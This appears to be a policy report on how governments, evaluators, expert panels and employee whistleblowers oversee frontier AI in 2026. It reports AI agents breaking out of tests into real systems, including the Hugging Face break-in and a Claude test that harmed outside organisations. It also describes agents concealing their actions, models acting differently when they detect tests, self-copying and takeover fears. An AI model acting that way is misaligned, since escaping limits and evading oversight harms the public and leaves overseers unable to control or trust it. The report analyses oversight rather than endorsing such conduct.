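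Thallam (2026) argues in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* that Congress could plausibly create a reporting regime. Thallam attributes the recent failures to faulty test environments rather than to models outsmarting the people overseeing them, and says that years-old cybersecurity standards would have prevented these faults. If so, companies could learn a lot from each other's reports, because any of them could make the same mistakes in setting up a test.

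### Government testers

A government that tests models itself can find risks before they cause an incident. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, advises ministers and officials. It began in 2023 without legal power to require developers to hand over models, so it has relied on agreements with them. It is not a regulator and cannot stop a release, even when a test result is worrying.

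AISI can publish what it finds, even when its own test has gone wrong. On 4 August 2026 it reported on a test of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. AISI had asked the model to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. It had left internet access on, as it normally did, and the model ran without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. In nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI has since stopped enabling internet access as standard. Anthropic studied the transcripts and published its assessment in October, alongside an independent report on AISI's website. The test created a risk to the public, but it also gave the government and the developer evidence about the model.

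The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology in the Commerce Department. It informs that department and the national security agencies. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. Tom's Hardware reported that its main work, testing models for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and chemical weapons, had hardly changed.

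CAISI also obtains models by agreement. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before and after release. Developers may supply versions with reduced or no safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Testing these versions matters because a model that refuses dangerous requests may still be capable of fulfilling them. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described the agreements as a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first.

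No law compels companies to make these agreements, which The Next Web interpreted partly as a way to show cooperation before the government made it compulsory. CAISI is close to the politicians it informs. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, was its director for four days in 2026 before being pushed out. A government tester can therefore have good technical access and still be vulnerable to pressure from above, as a company's own safety staff can be.

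### The June order and the September accord

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary framework for government access to powerful AI models before their release. Companies could give national security agencies up to 30 days with their most cyber-capable models. The order did not give the government authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026).

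The White House completed the framework by its August deadline but did not publish it. Axios reported in *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) that officials would not disclose what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would begin to use it. The next day, officials reviewed the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies. Only a select group of companies would know the details, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller developers objected to being left out.

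Keeping individual hacking tests secret makes sense because a developer could train a model to pass them and an attacker could learn from them. These reasons apply less to the general rules about which models qualify, who reads the results and what happens after a bad result. If those rules are secret, employees cannot tell whether their company has followed them, and legislators cannot tell whether a warning reached anyone.

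The leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI signed the public White House accord of 29 September with Trump, who called it "morally binding". According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), the companies promised to adopt strong internal controls, have an independent external auditor assess whether the controls worked, and set up a board committee to consider the auditors' reports. The text left open the possibility of making these steps law later.

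The accord had no dates until December, when the six companies agreed to hire an auditor and form an internal team to monitor model safety, both by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum standards for technical controls and will aim to hold a board committee meeting. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, noted that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Under the published terms, the auditor also assesses the company's own controls, so a company with undemanding controls could receive a good report.

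### What METR saw at OpenAI

METR's investigation of the break-in is the best-documented example of outside evaluation. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. Two investigators from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices, and they described the access they had and its limits.

OpenAI had planned a two-day visit. The investigators began with about 285 transcripts, which the company had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When they noted that the data was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back twice and eventually provided about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited written reasoning. It also supplied the message board's contents, and nine of its researchers answered questions. Wijk and colleagues traced a random sample of 100 messages to check the coverage and concluded that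 they had the vast majority of the relevant activity.

The extra visits mattered because OpenAI had chosen the first 285 of the 1,300 transcripts itself. If it had picked them at random, the investigators would have had about an 8% chance of missing a behaviour that appeared in only ten of the 1,300 (0.78¹⁰). No such chance can be calculated for the company's own selection, because its search could have missed behaviour it did not think to look for.

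The investigators also could not search the training data for similar incidents or run the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated and said its own researchers could not use either. They relied heavily on AI agents to read transcripts too long for people, and found these agents unreliable. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to rerun every model involved and search the training data.

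OpenAI and the investigators agreed that the investigation would cover seven questions and the period from 26 June to 13 July. That scope excluded the agents' use of similar message boards during training since May and their later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure. It also excluded the company's safeguards, the quality of its internal investigation and its plans for preventing another incident.

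OpenAI could remove any information that was not already public, though the investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work. OpenAI cited intellectual property in limiting them to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in their private report. They paraphrased others and stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they had noted.

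Evaluators who refuse payment from a company can still depend on it for their next invitation. Wijk and colleagues acknowledged that an unwelcome report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this had affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions. They stood by their substantive conclusions.

OpenAI published its own account on the same day, 26 August. The commentator thezvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, praised the outside investigation and complained that OpenAI had written little about its decisions and safety culture. The outside investigators could not address those subjects because the agreed questions did not cover them. Together, the two accounts described the agents' behaviour in detail but explained much less about why OpenAI's managers had let them run for so long.

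On 30 September METR's president testified at a Senate subcommittee hearing on rogue AI agents (Painter 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). In November OpenAI agreed to host METR and three other assessors. Senators and the company had evidently heard METR, but the public record does not show whether OpenAI would have run its next tests differently without the investigation.

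### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has examined Anthropic under several arrangements. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues at length that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. It claims, among other things, that the models probably lack strong hidden abilities and that safeguards would be somewhat likely to limit the harm from serious undetected misalignment.

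For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR's reviewers read the internal version of the document and nothing else. Anthropic could veto publication or remove any passage but did neither. In response to its comments, the reviewers changed only minor wording and some details of method. They tentatively agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

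Anthropic let such criticism appear, which is evidence in its favour. But if it had used its veto, the public might never have known the review existed. Readers of published reviews can see how a company responds to the criticism it allows, but they can't learn from them about any criticism it has blocked.

In November METR worked with much more information and under better terms. Anthropic gave it a private version of the risk report and extensive other data on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold for automated AI research.

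In a companion assessment, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. Readers therefore know that important evidence exists, but have to trust METR's judgment of it.

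Five days later Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It attributed this to what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not to what it had observed in current models. The timing suggests that METR's work may have contributed, but Anthropic had the same data and could have reached the decision alone.

Two smaller cases give clearer evidence of influence. After reviewing an earlier risk report from February 2026, METR (2026) published an updated review that anticipated changes to the report's public version. In August, while gathering transcripts that METR had requested but not yet read, Anthropic found a set that its own search for security incidents had missed. These revealed a fourth case in which a Claude model had broken into a real system, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then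 widened its search from about 141,000 transcripts to roughly 481 million and found no other case as serious.

### Who should choose what evaluators see

Critics of voluntary access can point to most of these terms. OpenAI helped to set the questions and dates and chose the first transcripts, and Anthropic held a veto over the October review. A company can also decline to take part, and those with the most to hide have the strongest reason to do so. Only Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI joined the pilot study in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), so it offered no information about xAI's internal use of its models.

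The companies also have real reasons to limit disclosure. A detailed account of the Hugging Face attack could help someone repeat it, and raw reasoning can reveal how a developer trains its models. Anthropic justified redacting the November evidence partly on safety grounds, because faster progress by competitors could increase the danger that METR was assessing. A company may also show an evaluator very little if it expects the evaluator to publish everything.

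These concerns are a much stronger reason to limit what evaluators publish than what they examine. A company can protect its secrets by requiring evaluators to work on its premises and redacting what they publish. A narrow scope keeps evidence from evaluators as well as the public, so no independent party can judge whether the omission matters. A veto is worse for the public than a redaction because it can hide that anything is missing.

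From January 2028, Illinois will require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must have no financial interest in the company. The company must provide the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, but it can insist on confidentiality and on-site review. The company must also publish a redacted report and keep a full copy, which state officials may ask to see. The auditor will check whether the company followed its published framework and the law's procedures, but not whether its models are safe.

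The EU Code of Practice calls for testing closer to the kind METR does. Its signatories promise to have independent evaluators test each new frontier model, with adequate access to the model and staff. The code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days before release. The company still chooses the evaluator, and it can skip the outside test if it considers the new model "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, a judgment it makes largely from its own evidence.

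## Expert advisory bodies in democracies and at the United Nations

Few officials who receive an incident report or test result can judge the evidence themselves, so many governments ask panels of scientists for advice. These experts cannot stop the release of an AI system, and their advice matters only if someone with that power acts on it.

### How advice becomes a decision

Whoever appoints an expert panel can choose people who are likely to agree with them, and whoever sets its question can leave out a subject. A panel asked to study jobs, for example, will probably not warn about models that copy themselves. If the panel publishes its advice, legislators and journalists can use it even when a minister would prefer to ignore it, although experts may be franker in private. If officials must reply to the advice, they have to make a decision and leave a record of it.

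The table compares six bodies on these points, two of them mainly for contrast. The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies advises the European Commission. The Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence* lists the advice on AI that the group issued in November 2026. The US Department of Homeland Security had an AI board until January 2025.

| Body | Who appoints the experts | Who sets the question | Is the advice public? | Must anyone reply? |
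|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU scientific panel | European Commission | Commission, but members can start an alert themselves | Opinions are, except for confidential material | Yes, the AI Office must act on an alert or close it |
| California expert group | Governor chose three leaders | Governor | Yes, both draft and final version | No |
| International AI Safety Report | Governments nominate advisers, but the chair leads a separate writing team | Governments set the subject, writers decide the content | Yes | No |
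| UN scientific panel | General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | General Assembly sets the scope, panel chooses topics for short briefs | Yes | No, but governments discuss the annual report |
| European Group on Ethics | European Commission | Commission or the group itself | Yes | Not under its published procedure |
| US Homeland Security AI board (closed) | Secretary of Homeland Security | The department | Its main framework was | No |

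### The EU's scientific panel

The EU's AI Act created a panel of independent experts to help the AI Office supervise general-purpose models. The European Commission appointed 60 members on 1 June 2026, and they nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Ireland as chair. Most work in universities, according to the Commission, and the others come from public bodies, independent research or civil society. No member may work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence.

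The panel's most important power is the "qualified alert", a formal warning to the AI Office. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the panel can issue one when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for "systemic risk". The law presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. An alert about systemic risk can lead the Commission to classify the model as a systemic risk, which gives its developer extra duties.

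The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure:

1. Members prepare an alert, which they may do at any time on their own initiative. It must give the relevant facts, the reasons for concern and the developer's contact details.
2. A majority of all members, currently 31 of 60, votes to issue it.
3. The panel sends the alert to the AI Office through a secure website.
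4. The AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to act or close the alert. It can first ask for more information, in which case the two weeks start only when it has an answer.
5. If the AI Office decides to act, it informs the AI Board, which represents the member states. It can then demand documents, evaluate the model or ask the developer to take measures. Three panel members advise on the next steps.

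The engineer in the invented case could not issue an alert but could take the finding to a panel member. That member would have to persuade 30 colleagues, most of whom could not see the company's logs. The panel can also ask the Commission to demand information from a developer, if a third of the panel's members agree and the panel needs the information for one of its tasks. Only three panel members would see the developer's answer.

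The AI Office must give reasons if it refuses such a request for information, but the regulation does not explicitly require it to give reasons for closing an alert. The rules on publication cover the panel's "opinions or recommendations" and do not mention alerts. The public might therefore never learn that 31 experts had warned about a model and that the AI Office had closed the alert. The AI Office also helps to run the panel's secretariat, so the panel relies on support from the body it is supposed to alert.

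So far, the panel's documented influence has been informal. On 9 October 2026, it held a special meeting on loss of control with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. It then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November. The panel asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the breach had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed. The Commission's account mentions no formal alert and does not show whether the AI Office would have sent the requests without the panel.

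An alert about a similar incident could run into a legal problem. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported doubts about whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a test environment. The AI Office may also lack the capacity to follow up. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) noted criticism of the pace and resourcing of enforcement. The following month, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarised an open letter in which three campaign groups urged the EU to go beyond asking questions and, if necessary, to evaluate models, remove them from the market and impose fines. The groups also asked for more capacity to verify what developers declare about themselves.

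### The California report and SB 53

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of frontier models, and asked three academic and policy leaders for a report on how the state should regulate AI. They published a draft in March 2025, invited comments and released the final version on 17 June. Bommasani and colleagues, who wrote the report, offered eight principles, which they summed up as "trust but verify", and did not argue for or against any bill. They argued that lawmakers should consider modelling, simulations and historical cases as well as harm that has already occurred.

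Newsom signed SB 53 about three months later. It followed the advice on transparency closely and the advice on verification much less so.

| Advice in the report | What SB 53 did |
|---|---|
| Require developers to publish safety information | Adopted for large developers |
| Have third parties check developers' claims, and protect those evaluators from legal action | Developers must disclose how they use outside evaluators, but need not hire any, and evaluators get no legal protection |
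| Protect whistleblowers, including contractors | Adopted for some employees only |
| Create a system for reporting harm after release | Adopted, with narrow definitions of an incident |
| Keep thresholds up to date | A state department recommends changes each year, but legislators must make them |

There is fairly good evidence that the report changed the law. In early 2025, SB 53 dealt with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. In July, after the final report came out, Senator Scott Wiener added requirements for transparency and incident reporting, and said he did so because of the experts' recommendations.

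Wiener also had a tactical reason to credit the report, because the governor who had commissioned it would decide whether to sign the bill. SB 1047 had already included the main ideas (safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection), along with independent audits and liability rules that SB 53 left out. The experts may have contributed more by identifying rules that the governor would accept than by discovering a danger.

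### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England asked for a shared scientific account of advanced AI. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second full edition of the resulting report in February 2026, with contributions from more than 100 experts. The report covers general-purpose AI and concentrates on risks from its most advanced abilities, including misuse, malfunctions and loss of control.

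Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of an advisory panel. The published list includes China but not the United States. The nominees commented on a draft, as did senior researchers, companies and civil society groups. However, the writing team and the chair, Yoshua Bengio, had full discretion over the text. At the United Nations' climate panel, by contrast, governments approve the summary of each major report line by line. This gives them a stake in the result but also lets them delay or soften it.

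The writers did not need to reach a consensus, and the report does not necessarily represent the views of any one contributor, including the chair. The writers considered reviewers' comments and used them "where appropriate". Where experts disagree about the future, the report often gives a range of outcomes. For example, it presents a slowdown, continued progress at the recent rate and dramatic acceleration as plausible for AI up to 2030. A minister who reads it learns how widely experts disagree, but still has to decide which outcome to prepare for.

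The report makes no policy recommendations, so it is hard to tie a decision to it. Ministers do know its message, though. British and Indian ministers wrote forewords, and Singapore's minister Josephine Teo discussed it with Bengio at a session in February 2026, summarised in dig.watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026). The report's influence is clearest in other experts' work. For example, Bommasani and colleagues took their definition of artificial general intelligence from the first edition.

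The report can also make a specific warning more believable. The 2026 edition explains that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so testers may miss dangerous abilities before release. An official who had read this would have more reason to believe the engineer whose model copied itself only when it saw no signs of a test.

### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. After an open call, the Secretary-General recommends candidates and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer. Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest, but the resolution does not bar people who work for AI companies.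 More than 2,600 people applied, according to the Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact*.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is charged with assessing existing research and publishing one report a year, plus short briefs when it sees a need. It may inform policy but not prescribe it, and military AI is outside its mandate. The panel presents its annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments and others that lasts up to two days, but no government has to respond.

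The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution founding its artificial intelligence panel without a vote in August 2025. Six months later, the United States insisted on a vote on the panel's members and called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. The Assembly approved the members by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Ukraine abstained, citing the Russian nominee's reported links to a state-owned bank. Britain asked the panel to publish its rules for handling disagreements. China voiced no objection to the panel but wanted it to make capacity-building a core issue.

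The American vote against the panel matters more than the lopsided result suggests, because the United States has the most direct power over frontier developers. Most of the governments that welcomed the panel have little. The *Preliminary Report* of July (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 leading AI supercomputers, and China 15%. Two Americans and two Chinese nevertheless sit on the panel, so scientists from the two countries have at least one place to work out what they agree on.

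The panel's preliminary report appeared less than five months after its members were appointed. It warned that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that most countries, including many advanced economies, do not have the expertise to assess frontier models. The report represents "broad consensus", so the panel can publish without every member endorsing every point, but readers cannot tell which members dissented from which finding. The first full report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026).

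The first brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI covered the break-in at Hugging Face and came out on 21 September 2026, two months after OpenAI made the incident public. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) draws two lessons: people had overlooked basic cybersecurity and, more seriously, current training can produce agents that pursue their own goals and conceal what they do. The panel concluded that stopping this incident did not show that people could control more capable agents, but the panel did not predict a severe loss of control.

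### US federal boards after a change of government

In April 2024 the Department of Homeland Security set up an Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board, as President Biden's executive order on AI had directed. Its members included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Alphabet and Nvidia, as well as academics and civil rights leaders. That November the department published a framework, developed with the board, for the safe use of AI in critical infrastructure such as power grids.

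Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. The department's acting secretary also issued a memo ending all memberships of its advisory committees, including the AI board. The memo cited the misuse of resources and the need to put national security first, but did not discuss the quality of any committee's advice.

Congress created another body, the National AI Advisory Committee, by statute, so a president cannot abolish it by executive order. But the Commerce Department appoints its members, and an administration can leave seats empty or ignore the committee's advice.

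A democracy can lose a channel for expert advice overnight, without a court case or a vote in the legislature, though new governments are entitled to choose their own advisers and voters may want them to. The former members remained free to speak in public, and California continued with its own report, which would be much harder in a country where one party controls every level of government. A later Federal News Network commentary, *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026), called for the government to rebuild its expertise.

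The other bodies are not permanent either. The General Assembly may reconsider the UN panel during a review in its 2027–28 session. The EU panel is more secure because the AI Act requires it, although the Commission chooses its members again every two years.

### Are panels too slow?

The *Preliminary Report* cites a finding that the length of certain software tasks AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, it grows by a factor of 3.3 to 8 in the year between two annual reports. The EU panel also took a long time to set up, with its members appointed almost 15 months after the regulation that established it.

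Short briefs and alerts only partly solve this problem. The UN panel took two months to assess the Hugging Face break-in, even though METR's investigators had published their own findings in just over a month. The AI Office must answer a complete EU alert within two weeks. If the engineer's company plans to release its model in three weeks, the panel has only one week to hear about the problem, write the alert and vote. Panels are therefore poorly suited to stopping a particular release, but they are fast enough to influence legislation. In California, the experts took nine months, and the legislature took about as long to pass the bill.

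### Does industry capture them?

Companies had seats on the Homeland Security board, and 18 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, reviewed the *International AI Safety Report*. A company that reviews a draft can correct mistakes, but it can also press for milder wording, and readers do not see its comments. However, the report names its reviewers, and the writers decide what to change. The report lists none of the writers as working for a frontier developer.

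The EU's stricter rule on conflicts of interest still leaves some ties to AI developers in place. One panel member, Hjalmar Wijk, co-wrote METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and the investigation relied on OpenAI's cooperation. Such members bring first-hand knowledge, so excluding everyone whose organisation depends on developers for access would make the panel more independent but less informed. The EU publishes members' declarations of interest, which at least lets outsiders judge the trade-off.

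Industry also has influence even without seats on these bodies, because it holds most of the evidence. The UN panel and the *International AI Safety Report* rely on what companies and researchers disclose. Of the four bodies, only the EU panel has a legal way to obtain a developer's internal documents, and the Commission can refuse to use it.

Another concern is that a small circle of researchers dominates these bodies. Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, co-chairs the UN panel, sits on the EU panel and reviewed the California draft. The two lead writers in California, Rishi Bommasani and Scott Singer, also contributed to the *International AI Safety Report*. Some overlap is inevitable because there are few experts to choose from, but ministers should not treat agreement among several panels as independent confirmation.

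### Do governments ignore them?

Governments can ignore most of this advice without explaining why. When the UN panel released its preliminary report, Secretary-General António Guterres told governments, "Do not wait" (United Nations, 2026), but he could not make them act. Expert advice had more effect in California, where the governor who requested it could also sign a law and legislators already had a bill to amend.

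A duty to reply would place little burden on a government. By convention, the British government answers reports from parliamentary select committees within two months. A government could make the same promise to an AI panel and state which findings it accepts, what it will do and why it rejects the rest. Officials could still write an empty reply, but employees, journalists and opposition legislators could compare the government's stated reasons with what happened later. The EU could go further by requiring the AI Office to publish its reasons whenever it closes an alert, with trade secrets removed.

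## Public warnings by AI company employees

An employee who resigns in public or signs an open letter is relying on journalists to report the warning, voters to start worrying, legislators to then hold hearings or propose bills, and executives or officials to respond to the pressure. A warning that millions of voters have seen is harder for ministers to ignore quietly than the advice of an expert panel.

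Public warnings by AI company employees work best in a democracy, where no single person controls every step between the warning and the government's response. Journalists in a free press spread the warning and question the person who gave it. Independent legislators can summon witnesses and demand documents even if the head of government objects. Competitive elections give them a reason to do so, since opponents can criticize them for inaction. In a country with an active press but an obedient legislature, a warning may cause a public scandal without leading to a hearing.

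Anyone can issue a public warning, but those who do have little protection. The American laws that cover AI employees mainly protect reports to officials and managers, not to the public. A general opinion seldom reveals a trade secret, so calling a company reckless is legally safer than publishing its test results. The engineer in the hypothetical case would probably breach a confidentiality agreement by posting the self-copying model's logs. Public warnings therefore tend to be broad, which makes them easy for journalists to cover but hard for policymakers to turn into rules.

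### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, employees of several AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" that development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

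The letter had 1,134 signatories on its first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and 1,324 by early August, according to Willison (2026). *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) includes a saved copy of the first day's list, with 867 names and 267 anonymous entries. Nearly a quarter of those signatories withheld their names, even though Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signed the letter. Some may have feared their employers, while others may only have wanted to avoid attention.

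*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, reproduces an early count in which 9.8% of staff at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its DeepMind laboratory had signed the letter. These figures are rough because they use LinkedIn headcounts. Elon Musk's AI company was notably absent.

The signatories wrote to the government because they thought slowing down alone would put any company at too great a disadvantage. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared this situation to the prisoner's dilemma in game theory. Suppose two companies score the possible outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). Racing while the rival slows down scores 4, slowing down together scores 3, racing together scores 2, and slowing down alone scores 1. Whatever the rival does, a company gains a point by racing, so both race and score 2, although both would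 prefer 3. An agreement can solve this only if each side can check that the other is keeping to it, and the signatories said in their letter that the tools for this did not exist.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its wording and that he had already discussed with White House officials the need to pace AI, Axios reported. The letter is therefore good evidence that staff and executives shared a concern, but weak evidence that staff changed executives' minds. A commenter on thezvi's article argued that employees have more influence over managers than over national policy, citing the OpenAI staff who helped bring Altman back in 2023. Those employees had threatened to leave, whereas the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" made no threat.

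On 3 September, five sponsors of state AI laws in New York, Illinois and California called on developers to negotiate a framework, verifiable by third parties, for pacing their work. The sponsors expected AI to advance faster than governments could act (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*).

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

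On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first main stage of building a model, and he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune, put his audience at 100 million people. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reported that the posts had 169 million views by 13 September, 28 times as many as the safety researcher Jan Leike's earlier resignation from OpenAI. One person can account for several views, so the number of readers was probably lower.

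Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested. He told *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) that he no longer had anything to gain by raising the company's valuation, although he still held shares in OpenAI. Giving up the Anthropic shares is much stronger evidence that he was sincere than that he was right.

Some of Coxon's former colleagues provided better evidence because they still worked for the company he was criticising. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Amodei wrote, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him," according to paddo.

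Coxon was more measured in his interview with Mills. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he expected competitive pressure to make companies cut corners. He also said that models now routinely recognise when someone is testing them, a specific problem that legislators could ask companies about.

### Four company leaders in nine hours

On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for the industry to slow the rate at which it makes models more capable. Amodei's first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was the Hugging Face break-in. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents that was just as badly misaligned could take over the entire internet.

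In the essay, Amodei proposed that each company give outside evaluators the same kind of access as its own employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of AI development, and that democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for its competitors. Amodei did not propose halting training, and he warned that American companies could slow down only by as much as their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

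Musk endorsed the essay an hour later, Altman early that afternoon, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind that evening, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Altman also promised access for outside evaluators. However, the four had not agreed on how much they would slow down, and Hassabis said the details still needed work.

### David Robinson and trial and error

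David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, announced his departure in an essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October. He wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough", according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). TechCrunch reported no connection between his resignation and OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, which had become public two days earlier.

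Robinson's argument was more specific than Coxon's. OpenAI releases a model, looks for problems and then improves its safeguards, a method it calls iterative deployment. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes Robinson as writing that this method "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures grow as systems become more capable. If, for example, each launch had a 5% chance of a serious failure, the chance of at least one would be 46% over 12 launches and 92% over 50.

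Real users find faults that testers miss, so trial and error makes sense if a company can repair the damage and learn from it. Robinson thought AI was outgrowing this method. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that he wanted companies to work more like nuclear plants. OpenAI replied that it was continuing to strengthen its safety practices.

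Two days later Coxon testified before the New York City Council that companies were being "extremely reckless given the stakes", as reported in the Jamaica Observer's *'Reckless' AI firms can't control models, says whistleblower* (2026). The hearing gave him an official audience, but a city council has little power over how companies train their models.

### What Congress and the White House did

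Members of Congress reacted quickly to the alarm in September, and some begged House Speaker Mike Johnson to keep the chamber in session. By mid-month, members had introduced dozens of AI bills, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, planned a bill to require developers to build a shutdown mechanism into their systems. Bernie Sanders, an independent, wanted to ban superintelligence, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, had a bipartisan bill on national security, civil liberties and labour protections.

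Senators from both parties nevertheless said that none of these bills would advance (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Republican Rick Scott pointed out that Congress had not even finished the budget. Democrat Mark Warner said, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." None of the three bills had become law by early December, and like the whistleblower bills, they will lapse in January unless Congress passes them first.

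The White House did more, but imposed no new legal duties on companies. Besides the voluntary accord and its December deadlines for auditors, it gave its new task force 120 days to examine AI's risks. These steps only partly answered the July letter, which asked for ways to slow development across countries. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, welcomed a new hotline with China for reporting incidents. The hotline may help the two governments respond to an accident, but it does not slow AI development.

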